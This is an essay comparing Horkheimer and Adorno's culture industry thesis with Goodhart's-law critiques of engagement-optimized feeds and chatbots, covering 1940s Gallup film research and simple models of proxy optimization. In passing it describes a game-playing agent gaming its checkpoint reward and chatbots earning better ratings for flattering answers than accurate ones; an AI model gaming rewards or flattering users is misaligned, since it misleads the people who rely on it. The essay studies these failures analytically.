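# The Culture Industry Thesis and Critiques of Engagement-Optimized AI

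## The culture industry thesis and the systems it is now compared with

In the 1940s, the German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno used "culture industry" to mean commercial culture produced as one system that treats its audience as an object of calculation. They argued that the companies behind film, radio, magazines and popular music made standardized products and defended them by pointing to public demand, which the companies had done much to form. Some writers now see social media feeds, streaming services and generative AI as a later version of this system, an algorithmic culture industry. Engineers usually attribute the faults of such systems to the use of a measure, such as viewing time, in place of something harder to record. The software optimizes the measure so heavily that it no longer reflects what it was meant to represent. The two explanations overlap a good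 deal, and it is not obvious that the older one adds anything to the newer.

### Horkheimer, Adorno and their book

Horkheimer (1895–1973) became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930. The institute had grown out of a Marxist study group, and he wanted it to combine philosophy with empirical research on economics, psychology and culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Max Horkheimer*, the Gestapo seized the institute's building shortly after Hitler became chancellor in 1933. Horkheimer lost his professorship and went to Geneva and then, in 1934, to New York, where Columbia University housed the institute. He moved to the Los Angeles area in 1941.

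Adorno (1903–1969) was a philosopher and composer who had studied with Alban Berg in Vienna. The Nazis expelled him from his university post, and he left Germany in 1934 for Oxford, then New York, then southern California. In the United States he studied radio music for the Princeton Radio Project under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, so he knew American audience research firsthand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theodor W. Adorno*, the first essay he wrote there argued that people judged hit songs by their profits as much as by their quality, and that radio listeners took in separate effects without following the piece as a whole.

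By their own account, Horkheimer and Adorno began their joint book as early as 1942 and dictated long stretches of it together. In December 1944, friends and associates of the institute received a mimeographed typescript of more than 300 pages called *Philosophische Fragmente*, as Schmidt (1998) recounts in *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*. The Amsterdam house Querido published a revised text in 1947 as *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947). The book's subject is much wider than entertainment. Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to explain why societies with the means to free people from want and fear had produced fascism. They looked for part of the cause in reason itself, which they argued had been reduced to calculating means and so had become an instrument of domination. The culture industry chapter traces this development in film and radio, where, according to the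 preface, enlightenment consists mainly in "the calculation of effects" and in techniques of production and distribution.

The chapter is less finished than its tone suggests, and Horkheimer and Adorno did not claim it was a complete theory of mass media. They called it more fragmentary than the rest of the book. The 1944 version ended with the words "to be continued", and in its preface they promised later work on the positive aspects of mass culture. Schmidt found that both passages were gone from the 1947 version, for which Adorno also removed much of the Marxist vocabulary. In the opening chapter, for instance, "capitalism" became "the economic system". In the preface to the 1969 edition, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that they no longer stood by everything in the book.

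### Why they dropped "mass culture"

Drafts of the book used the phrase "mass culture". In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, an essay of the 1960s, Adorno explained that the authors replaced it with "culture industry" because defenders of commercial entertainment could take "mass culture" to mean a culture that rises spontaneously from the masses, a modern kind of folk art. The new term placed the origin with companies, which make these products more or less to plan, for mass consumption. The products in turn largely determine how people consume them. Adorno granted that the industry could hardly exist without adapting to its public, but he denied that the customer was king. He wrote that the industry treated the masses as "an object of calculation", a quantity it had to estimate.

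Adorno used "industry" loosely. The word referred to the standardization of the product, such as the Western that every moviegoer knows, and to the rationalization of distribution, but not strictly to how the product was made. Film studios divided labour and used machinery, but individual forms of production survived in them. Adorno compared the culture industry to the rationalization of office work, which is industrial in its organization even where nobody manufactures anything. A software company that makes no songs or films, and only decides which ones each person sees or hears, could therefore still belong to the culture industry on his definition.

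### The thesis in plain terms

Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, the chapter at issue, proceed by assertion and example more than by stepwise argument. Their thesis comes down to five claims:

1. Film, radio and magazines form one system, and its branches follow the same rules.
2. The products are standardized: producers build them on fixed patterns whose parts they can exchange without changing the whole.
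3. Differences between products lie mostly on the surface, and they serve to sort consumers into groups, each with something made for it.
4. The public does want these products, but the want is a manufactured need, one that the industry produces or fixes, then satisfies, and then cites as its reason.
5. The economic power of those in control explains this outcome; the technology by itself does not.

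Horkheimer and Adorno took their examples from the popular music, film and radio of their time. They thought a practised listener could guess the rest of a hit song from its first notes and would feel flattered when it came. In film, they saw the hero's brief disgrace and the heiress's humbling as ready-made devices that fit into any plot. They compared films from Warner Brothers and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer to cars from Chrysler and General Motors, and thought the differences in both cases were basically illusory. Adorno called this sort of variation pseudo-individualization, meaning surface variety that makes a standardized product seem singular or freely chosen. On ownership, Horkheimer and Adorno noted that the largest broadcaster depended on the electrical industry and the film studios depended on the banks.

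Adorno and Horkheimer accepted that the public favoured the culture industry, but wrote that this attitude "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it". They also did not think that people were simply fooled, since the chapter ends with consumers who see through the products and still feel compelled to buy them. A survey that found satisfied listeners would therefore not have troubled them, which makes their position resilient but also hard to test.

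Adorno admitted that research had not produced an airtight case for the harmful effects of particular products, and relied instead on the proverb that steady drops hollow the stone. An outside critic in the 1940s could have offered little better evidence. Companies now log what each user saw and did next, so some of the claims can be tested against data.

### Recommender systems, chatbots and what they optimize

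A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Such systems choose the rows of films on a Netflix home screen and order the posts in a social media feed. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls them the dominant means of curating culture in the digital era, which involves selecting, organizing and promoting what consumers can find. Editors, broadcast programmers and shopkeepers previously did this for groups of people rather than for individuals.

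A chatbot is a program that responds in ordinary language to requests, such as for a dinner recipe or help with a difficult letter. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Unlike a recommender, a chatbot writes the item it serves. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes recommender algorithms as selecting content for people, and generative AI as combining that automated filtering with automated creation. In 1940s terms, one program would be doing the work of both studio and distributor.

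Companies use recorded signals of engagement and approval to improve both kinds of system. Engagement is user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. Someone might watch a cooking video to the end, comment on it and open the app again the next morning, but none of these actions shows whether the recipe was good. Approval is a judgement that a response is good, given as a rating or a choice between two responses. A user gives approval by pressing the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, and a paid rater does so by reading two answers to a medical question and picking one. Developers then adjust the model toward the answers that people prefer.

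Each of these signals is a proxy, a quantity that someone measures and optimizes in place of something else, called the target. In a school, for example, exam marks are a proxy for what pupils have learned.

The target of an engagement-optimized system is hard to name because engagement is used as a proxy for both company revenue and, less directly, viewer welfare. Anyone who says that a feed has failed therefore needs to specify which goal it failed to meet. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calls engagement a common proxy in systems that interact with people, and gives the example of video recommenders that pursue long viewing times to raise advertising revenue. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the value of Netflix's recommender by comparing engagement under it with engagement under other reasonable algorithms. It links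 engagement to subscriber retention, a business aim, and adds that better retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, although its model covers what viewers choose, not how well off they are afterwards.

### Goodhart's law as the usual diagnosis

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds informally that the harder people optimize a proxy, the less reliably it tracks the target. *CHASE* (2026), a study of what happens to online content when ranking is the only goal, similarly describes optimization pressure as weakening the tie between a proxy and its underlying objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats a common example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI agent rewarded for passing checkpoints learned to circle endlessly and collect them, earning an excellent score without ever finishing the race.

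The harm that Goodhart's law describes is possible but not certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which the target collapses as the proxy rises from cases in which the proxy stays informative and the target keeps rising with it. The outcome depends on the gap between the proxy and the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that collapse is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, because human preferences are complex and any proxy leaves much of them out.

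Products optimized for engagement fit this description closely, which is why the law is the usual explanation for what goes wrong with them. The operator can record vast numbers of clicks and hours of viewing at little cost, and the software continually adjusts to them. The benefit to the user appears slowly and is mostly private, so it seldom enters the data. A headline that promises more than the article delivers still gets the click, even if reading the article wastes the reader's time. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot when a flattering answer gets a better rating than an accurate one.

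This diagnosis also doesn't depend on a theory of capitalism or assume ill will, since a company that sincerely wanted to serve its users could run into the problem just as easily. Possible repairs include finding a better proxy or limiting how hard the system optimizes the current one.

### What the older thesis might add

The question is whether the culture industry thesis explains or predicts anything about these systems that proxy failure does not, and a resemblance is not enough to show that it does. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) applies Horkheimer and Adorno's remarks on assembly-line culture to image generators, and suggests that they might see AI artworks as more material for the mass media and a threat to high art. That may be right, but the comparison only applies an old label to a new product, and someone who had never read the chapter could make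 the same predictions about the images the software produces. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025), which draws on Adorno's friend Walter Benjamin, instead stresses that AI systems break with the past because they generate and transform culture, where earlier media transmitted or reproduced it. The thesis could offer more than a label in three places.

According to the culture industry thesis, mass culture is uniform, which was easy to argue about 1940s radio. Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, on which both parties speak, with broadcasting, which sent everyone identical programmes and gave listeners no way to reply. A personalized feed differs on both points, since it records each user's responses and shows each user a different selection. If the thesis also holds for these feeds, their selections should be alike beneath the surface, either in form or across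 the whole population of users. Goodhart's law by itself does not predict either more or less variety. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* observed that research on recommenders had converged on personalization and had left the cumulative effects of these systems on shared culture relatively unexplored.

Another is the shaping of wants. In the ordinary account of Goodhart's law, the target stays fixed while the proxy drifts away from it. If what the system serves changes what a person wants, a preference shift, the system might then satisfy that person completely, with proxy and target in agreement. A critic could still object that the system had produced the want it was satisfying, but it is hard to say what makes such a want worse than any other acquired taste. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* appeals to true psychological needs, including freedom, creativity and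 happiness. Adorno had ruled out the simplest version of that answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he held that society shapes needs so thoroughly that nobody can appeal to a basic, unchanging set of them.

The last candidate is control of the objective. An analysis by Goodhart's law starts after somebody has chosen a target and a proxy for it. Adorno and Horkheimer asked who makes that choice, and they distrusted the answer that technology or public demand had decided it. If a company's target is revenue, and its feed raises revenue while users regret the evenings they spent on it, no Goodhart effect has occurred from the company's standpoint. The users still have a complaint, but it is about the choice of target, and measuring revenue more accurately would not address it.

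## How audience measurement works in Horkheimer and Adorno's account

The claim that an industry forms the demand it cites needs an account of how companies find out what people want. Horkheimer and Adorno give theirs in scattered remarks on ticket sales, research charts and film stars in the culture industry chapter. They attribute the standardization of culture partly to measured response, but also to executives' habits, their fear of anything untried, and their dependence on other industries. A common summary includes only measured response, which makes the chapter read like an early description of engagement ranking.

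### The circle of manipulation and need

The culture industry claimed to be meeting public demand. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that this demand was part of a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need" that made the system more and more unified. A need is retroactive when the product comes first and people come to want it afterward.

The companies judged demand by box-office sales. According to the chapter, the film industry reorganized itself shortly before the First World War by deliberately accepting the public's needs as ticket sales recorded them. The pioneers of cinema had hardly thought this necessary, but the studio heads of the 1940s still took hits as their criterion. Ticket sales are limited evidence of need because they show only that people paid to see the films that were playing, not what they would have thought of films that no studio produced.

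Adorno and Horkheimer described consumers as statistics on the charts of research organizations, which divided them by income into red, green and blue areas. They thought propagandists used the same technique. Producers then graded their goods to match these groups. Studios made A films and B films, and publishers sold magazines in different price ranges. "Something is provided for all so that none may escape", Adorno and Horkheimer wrote. They argued that these distinctions had less to do with subject matter than with classifying and labelling the buyers.

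Consumers' choices appear to confirm the industry's classification of them. People are supposed to behave "as if spontaneously" according to the level the industry has already assigned them, and to pick the product made for their type. Suppose a studio decides that poorer districts want cheap westerns and books them into the cinemas there. Anyone who goes to the pictures will see a western, so the district's receipts will come from westerns and the studio's chart will look accurate. This requires no dishonesty, and the audience may well have enjoyed the film.

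The residents of that district may have wanted something else and settled for what was on, in which case a better film would draw them away as soon as it arrived. Or years of westerns may have taught them to like westerns. Adorno and Horkheimer relied on both explanations without separating them. They described a public that has to accept what the manufacturers offer, but they also wrote that the films people had already seen had taught them what to expect, so that they reacted automatically. Restricted choice distorts the record of what people want, while training changes what they want, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

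In the chapter's best-known line on the subject, the public calls for Mickey Rooney in preference to the tragic Garbo, and for Donald Duck instead of Betty Boop, and "the industry submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". Adorno and Horkheimer acknowledged that a studio loses money when it holds an expensive contract with a fading star, though they called the loss a legitimate expense for the system as a whole. They also wrote that demand had "not yet been replaced by simple obedience". On this account, the public can reject a particular star but cannot put forward a candidate of its own.

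### Executives, lenders and the fear of the untried

Adorno and Horkheimer dismissed the idea that the industry merely satisfied spontaneous wishes as "hot air". They pointed instead to its technical apparatus and staff, and to executives' determination not to approve anything that departed from "their own rules, their own ideas about consumers, or above all themselves". Executives can hold ideas about consumers without measuring audiences. If an executive wrongly believes that audiences hate sad endings and orders only happy ones, the company will have no ticket sales from sad endings to compare, so the error could last for decades without showing up in the accounts.

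Fear of loss also encourages sameness. The chapter describes an industry that "excludes the untried as a risk" and film-makers who distrust any manuscript without a bestseller behind it. Book sales are a measurement too, but the studio borrows them from publishing because it has no reliable forecast of its own. Harvard Business Reports (1930) described the same difficulty. Producers had to choose a story and cast months ahead, a mistake could be extremely costly, and nobody had yet found a way to be sure in advance that a picture would succeed. Studios therefore had good reason to repeat what sold last year. This sameness comes from knowing too little about the audience, so better measurement might reduce it.

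The remaining cause lies outside the industry. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the culture companies were weak compared with the steel, petroleum, electricity and chemical industries, and had to appease the people who ran them. Their example was the film studios' dependence on banks, which the historical record only partly supports. *The Hollywood Studio System in 1940-1941* reports that five of the eight largest film companies collapsed in the Depression and that Wall Street firms took direct control of Paramount, Fox, RKO and Universal. These four studios became more efficient and more attentive to the market, and their new chief executives came from the business side of the industry. But attempts to impose Wall Street's ideas of efficient production failed, and by the late 1930s people experienced in entertainment managed all the studios again. The financiers seem to have had more influence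 over who ran the companies than over how they made films.

### Does measurement drive the sameness or excuse it?

The passages support two readings of what measurement does. In the first, measurement makes products more alike. Companies record what people respond to and make more of it, so products converge on whatever scores well. In the second, measurement mainly justifies the sameness. Companies would make much the same things anyway, out of habit, caution and deference to power, and they cite the figures when somebody complains. A richer measure should change what companies make if the first reading is right, but if the second is right, it will only give them more detailed figures to cite.

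The box-office passage is the best evidence that measurement drives production. In it, Adorno and Horkheimer call the acceptance of recorded needs the material prerequisite of the film industry's expansion, which they would hardly have done if they considered it a pretext. The research charts also support this reading, as does a remark that studios invented a leading lady's name "on a statistical basis".

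The case for measurement as an excuse rests on passages where the chapter explains causes rather than only describing procedures. It introduces the circle to answer the industry's spokesmen and presents the executives' rules as the truer account. In a later, harsher passage, Adorno and Horkheimer objected to the question "What do people want?" because the industry asked it as though the public could reflect, while depriving the public of that capacity. They also expected the industry to have less need to ask. The stronger its position became, they wrote, the more summarily it could deal with consumers' needs, producing and disciplining them and even withdrawing amusement.

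A fading star costs a studio money, so audience measurement cannot be only an excuse. But measured response cannot be the whole cause either, because the executives' rules would then explain nothing. The passages fit together best if executives and lenders decide what kinds of film are possible and the box office then selects among them. Within that range the measurement is real and companies obey it, but it cannot justify the range, because the public was never asked about anything outside it. The common summary therefore describes the selection of individual products fairly well but omits most of what Adorno and Horkheimer thought was wrong with the industry.

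### "Not the measure but the ideology"

Adorno returned to the point in 1963, in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*. The masses, he wrote, are "not the measure but the ideology" of the culture industry. By "measure" he meant a standard that guides what the industry makes, not a statistic. An ideology here is a belief that makes an arrangement look justified and hides how it works. He claimed that companies speak of the masses as their standard, and that doing so protects them from criticism.

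In the same sentence, Adorno conceded that the industry could scarcely exist without adapting to the masses. The two halves of the sentence are consistent because adapting to people is different from serving them. An angler chooses bait to suit the fish and changes it if it fails, but the fish's preferences don't affect his purpose. A film company can likewise follow its audience closely from season to season while pursuing an aim that the audience did not choose.

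In the sentence before the formula, Adorno objects that this kind of adaptation treats the public's mentality as given and unchangeable, and then reinforces it, without considering how it might change. American producers, he noted, said that their pictures had to take account of the level of eleven-year-olds, and he commented that they would very much like to make adults into eleven-year-olds. In this example, the circle begins with the producers' low estimate of the audience, which need not be accurate. They make films to suit that estimate, and the audience gets used to the films.

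Adorno called these producers cynical, but his argument does not require them to be. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that the industry eliminates the independence of art "with or without the conscious will of those in control". Producers who sincerely believe in giving people what they want still hold the belief that Adorno called ideology.

### What studios and broadcasters measured

Some 56 million Americans went to the cinema every week in 1946, according to Time's *Cinema* (1946), which joked that they knew, or were told that they knew, exactly what they wanted. Finding out what audiences wanted had become a business by then, though for most of the industry's history it had been closer to guesswork. The early mogul Adolph Zukor liked to sit in a theatre, turn around and stare at the audience, according to the University of Notre Dame's *George Gallup in Hollywood*, an account of the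 film historian Susan Ohmer's book of the same name. Studios also read their fan mail and occasionally sent cards to clubs and civic groups to ask for opinions, as Ohmer explains in Columbia University Press' *An Interview with Susan Ohmer*.

The economic historian Gerben Bakker compares this early practice to the fashion trade, where intermediaries watched sales and customers. In *Building Knowledge about the Consumer* (2003), he dates the turn to systematic market research to the late 1930s, when rising sunk costs had made film companies need more information. In radio, the C. E. Hooper company telephoned homes during broadcasts and asked what people were listening to. The advertising agency Young & Rubicam used a mechanical device to track listeners' interest through a programme. The agency's director of research, George Gallup, became famous when his poll correctly predicted the 1936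 presidential election.

Gallup signed an exclusive contract with RKO in 1940 and set up the Audience Research Institute. Time reported that RKO's president, George Schaefer, had commissioned the work after seeing some unpublished Gallup polls. Gallup's interviewers used census data to build a cross-section of filmgoers aged 12 and up from all income groups and from cities, towns and farms. They found that teenagers bought more tickets than any other group, and they recorded the views of working-class viewers whom the studios had overlooked. Gallup treated titles, casts and stories as separate components of a film and tested each on its own. This method fits Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint that producers assembled films from exchangeable parts.

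By 1946 the clients of Gallup's firm, by then called Audience Research, Inc., included Samuel Goldwyn, Walt Disney, MGM and David O. Selznick. The firm gave an unmade picture a "Want-to-See" score based on its theme, title and cast. It treated the script, direction and acting together as a relatively unimportant fourth element. The title mattered a great deal because more than a quarter of moviegoers bought tickets knowing nothing else about the film. *Hitler's Children* tested well and *The Master Race* badly, although their themes were almost identical. The firm had tested 5,000 story ideas, of which 900 had become films. It offered to forecast an unreleased picture's gross to within 10 per cent.

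The firm tested finished pictures too. Members of a preview audience turned a dial towards "Like" or "Dull" as they watched, and a machine combined their responses into a single wavy line, which the studio used to decide where to cut. The line also guided advertising budgets. According to Time, producers had often spent heavily to rescue an expensive flop, but the firm advised them to spend less on a film that previewed badly and to give special treatment to one that did better than expected. This is a small, documented instance of the circle, in which a film that scores badly gets less publicity, fewer people hear of it, and its poor receipts seem to confirm the score. Some of the accuracy the firm claimed for its forecasts could have come from studios acting on them.

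### How far studios acted on the figures

The historians agree that research mattered by the 1940s, but individual cases show producers using it selectively. Bakker (2009), in *Industrialising the discovery process*, argues that adequate knowledge of consumers had become essential to survival in the film business, and opens with a title test from August 1944. Selznick had spent nearly $1.7 million on a Hitchcock film called *The House of Dr. Edwards* and disliked the title. Men preferred *Edwards* to *Spellbound* by a 15 per cent margin, and women preferred *Spellbound* by 13 per cent. Selznick used these figures to narrow the choice, but he chose *Spellbound* because he believed that women brought men to the cinema more than men brought women, and that Hitchcock's name would attract men anyway.

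Figures were also useful in negotiation. In 1939 a Gallup poll estimated that 56.5 million Americans were waiting to see *Gone With the Wind*, and Selznick used the number to bargain with cinemas over the terms for showing it. Ohmer notes that many studios wanted to advertise that Gallup was working for them. Both cases support the reading that measurement justifies decisions, although Selznick had to justify a price rather than a formula. David Ogilvy, who wrote most of the early reports for RKO, let his own preferences colour the results and referred to some of Abbott and Costello's admirers as "nether segments", according to the University of Notre Dame.

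Some Hollywood executives saw Gallup as an interloper who did not understand creative work, and after the war writers and actors objected to "machine made estimates" of their value. In *On the March*, the trade columnist Red Kann mocked the idea of films without pitfalls as a guided tour to Utopia. Other critics within the business said that surveys stifled innovation, a charge close to the one Adorno and Horkheimer were making at the same time. The resistance lasted a long time. The Los Angeles Times' *Audience tests* describes two market researchers who arrived in 1977 and found a "gut-oriented" business that still lagged behind the rest of American industry in product testing.

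The order of events is the strongest evidence that surveys did not play the main role in shaping Hollywood's formulas. By 1940, Warner Brothers had built its identity on reliable pairings of star and genre, such as James Cagney in crime films and Bette Davis in melodramas. B films, which *The Hollywood Studio System in 1940-1941* calls "ruthlessly formulaic", had developed early in the Depression. Gallup's contract with RKO came afterwards, so his research cannot have created these formulas. Box-office returns could have, and they probably did much to shape the A films, since studios used proven stars and genres to reduce their risk.

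For B films, even the returns are poor evidence of demand. The large studios sold films in blocks, often unseen, so a theatre owner who wanted the picture with the big star also had to take the cheap ones. Five of the studios also owned theatres. B films were therefore guaranteed screens before anyone had chosen to watch them, and by the end of the 1930s they made up as much as half the output of Warner Brothers, RKO and Fox. Adorno and Horkheimer had a better argument here than the one they used, since an executive could not cite the thousands of screens showing B films as proof of popular demand when the studios' own sales contracts had put the films there.

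### Whether anything could count against the circle

The obvious objection is that the theory seems to explain any outcome, not only the public's satisfaction, and so gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. Adorno and Horkheimer argued that if the public rebels, it can muster only the feeble resistance the industry has taught it. They wrote that the industry forgave Orson Welles for breaking the rules of film-making because his departures served as "calculated mutations" that confirmed the rules. In their account, even a flop is a legitimate expense.

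Adorno conceded in 1963 that research had produced no airtight case for the harmful effects of particular products, but he added that an "imaginatively designed experiment" could no doubt produce one, and more successfully than the financial interests concerned would find comfortable. He did not describe the experiment, and his concession did not extend to the circle between products and demand. According to Global Dialogue's *Culture Industry* (2023), he doubted in debates with Helmut Becker that short studies would settle much, because television acts together with the rest of the system and its effects appear only over decades of exposure. That is a fair warning about experiments that show people one programme and question them an hour later, but the claim can still be tested, since researchers in medicine routinely follow people for decades.

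The circle also depends on causal claims, each of which could be false. The most important is that what people see changes what they later choose. Two similar towns could receive different ranges of films for several years and then the same full range. If their choices soon became indistinguishable, the earlier films would have limited what people could pick without changing what they liked. Bakker quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who similarly thought that businesses could create popular tastes only within very narrow limits, and had to discover tastes before they could exploit and shape them. If he was right, the part of the circle in which films train people's tastes is weak, although their choices could still be severely restricted.

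Horkheimer and Adorno also claim that the industry sorts its public in advance and supplies each group with its assigned goods. Gallup's finding about teenagers counts somewhat against this, because the studios had not known that teenagers were their best customers and so can hardly have designed films for them. A defender could reply that the finding allowed the studios to start. Testing this would require checking whether teenagers' preferences moved towards the films then made for them, or whether the films moved towards preferences that teenagers already had.

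Horkheimer and Adorno made one prediction that could be proved wrong. They wrote that if most radio stations and cinemas closed, consumers would probably not lose very much and would feel no great urge to use them once their existence no longer made it obligatory. A long strike or shutdown would test this. If people went to considerable trouble to restore the entertainment they had lost, or made close copies of it themselves, the need for it would look less like something the industry had to keep producing. A few weeks of irritation would prove little either way, since habits take time to fade.

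The two readings of measurement can also be tested against each other. If surveys drove the sameness, the films of Gallup's clients should have grown more alike during the 1940s than the films of studios that did not use him. If surveys mostly supplied excuses, both groups should have changed in much the same way. One complication is that a client could quickly sell a story that scored badly to a studio outside the scheme, as Time noted. The non-clients' films would then include the clients' rejects, and the two groups might differ for that reason alone.

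## How optimizing a proxy goes wrong

Goodhart's law comes from a remark Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line about monetary targets. Central banks had chosen certain measures of money as targets, and the relationships that made those measures useful then broke down. In a later account, which the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reprints, he acknowledged that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he noted that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

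Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities the law concerns can be real rather than coincidental, but they depend on the institutional conditions under which the data were collected. A policy that relies on such a regularity may change those conditions.

Most people know Goodhart's law in another form, which holds that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people start aiming at it. This wording is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* traces the reformulation to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. It is stronger than the original, since Goodhart said only that regularities *tend* to collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that designers have to test a proxy under the kind of selection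 it will guide, because a correlation observed beforehand does not show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

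In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose a video's viewing time depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, such as appearing on a rainy Sunday. The video with the longest viewing time is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so it is probably not as good as its viewing time suggests. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four types to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance. The discount corrects the forecast, but it changes which video ranks first only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score based on ten viewers should be discounted more than one based on ten thousand.

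In **extremal** cases, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail outside it. People who watch a cooking channel for twenty minutes may well like it more than people who watch for five, but someone who appears to have watched for nine hours has probably fallen asleep with the television on. If a company learned the relationship from ordinary evenings and then optimized for the longest sessions, it would end up relying on that relationship in cases where it had never checked it.

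In the **causal** case, the company changes the proxy without changing the target. Good posts may attract many replies because they give people something to discuss. If the company then adds a prompt urging everyone to reply, replies go up but the posts don't improve. Autoplay can likewise increase viewing time without making the videos any better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that the length of a chatbot's answer is another example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

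**Adversarial.** Other people have their own goals and respond to the measure. Once publishers know that a feed ranks articles by clicks, they write misleading headlines to get more clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of case, in which people exploit a measure that somebody else uses, from one in which the person in charge pays people according to the measure. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A platform that pays creators by the view creates a similar incentive.

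Each mechanism needs a different fix. More data reduces random error and may show where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes, but it will not stop publishers from rewriting their headlines. Blaming Goodhart's law for a bad feed therefore explains fairly little unless the engineer also identifies which mechanism is responsible.

### Choosing one item from a hundred

A small calculation shows how much value can be lost by optimizing a proxy, even when nobody games it. Suppose each item in a feed has a value *v*, which is how much good it does the person who sees it, and a pull *p*, which is everything else that keeps people watching. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Engagement is their sum, *e* = *v* + *p*. The company can record *e* but not *v*.

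If the company could see value directly and picked the best of 100 items, the item's expected value would be about 2.51. If it picks the item with the highest engagement instead, the expected value is about 1.77. The standard deviation of *e* is √2, so the top item's expected engagement is about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. On average, half of that is value, because value and pull contribute equally to engagement.

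The user loses about 29 per cent of the achievable value but still does far better than with a random item, whose expected value is 0. Choosing from 10,000 items raises the expected value to 2.72. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a speculative paper that compares Goodhart's law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, uses the same kind of model and finds that the genuine share of the gain stays fixed as the number of candidates grows. Since the total gain grows, the paper's formula implies that the user's benefit and the waste both grow, which contradicts its conclusion that stronger optimization does not help.

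That reassurance depends on the normal curve. The last column below instead gives pull a heavy tail, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. It uses Student's *t*-distribution with two degrees of freedom, under which about 1 item in 200 has a pull above 10, whereas a normal curve would practically never produce such an item. Value still follows the normal curve.

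| Number of items | Expected value, choosing by value | Choosing by engagement, normal pull | Choosing by engagement, heavy-tailed pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0.04 |

When pull is heavy-tailed, a larger catalogue leaves the user worse off. Suppose an item has an engagement score of 10. If pull is normally distributed, the best guess is that half of the score is value. If pull is heavy-tailed, the item is most likely an ordinary one with extreme pull, and its expected value is only about 0.3. The more items the company searches, the more likely it is to find one like this.

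Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their paper is about chatbots, but one of its theorems covers any selection of items whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target among the selected items falls back to the average across all items as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the expected target rises without bound.

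How well a proxy works at the top depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the target has the heavier tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide at the top. This may sometimes be true of culture, if a few songs or books matter to people vastly more than the rest. When the target is bounded and the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, the paper estimates that even with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed often selects far more narrowly than that, so a company that reports a good overall correlation between engagement and satisfaction has not shown much about the items that reach the top.

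Pull might also do harm directly. If pull is again normally distributed and each unit removes half a unit of value, as when a post holds people's attention by making them angry, the item's net value is *v* − 0.5*p*. Choosing the top item of 100 by engagement then gives an expected net value of about 0.89, half the original figure. If each unit of pull removes a full unit of value, the expected net value is 0, so the selection brings the user no benefit on average. If each unit removes two units, the figure is −1.77, and choosing from 10,000 items lowers it to −2.72. In both of these cases, a random feed would be better, and a feed that picked the *least* engaging item would be better still.

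This reversal does not require a heavy tail, only that pull reduces value more than it increases engagement. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows the target and the error to be correlated, as they are here, and still finds that the target keeps rising in the normal case. But that result assumes that the target varies more than the error, which rules out a reversal and does not hold for harmful pull. The same paper gives an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to accompany low target values, and optimization drives the target down to its minimum. Thinner tails make the target fall faster in that example, so checking for heavy tails is not a complete test of danger.

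### Leaving out something people value

Even a proxy made up entirely of good things can fail if it leaves others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that optimizes a proxy based on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In their example, the designers of a feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only the first two.

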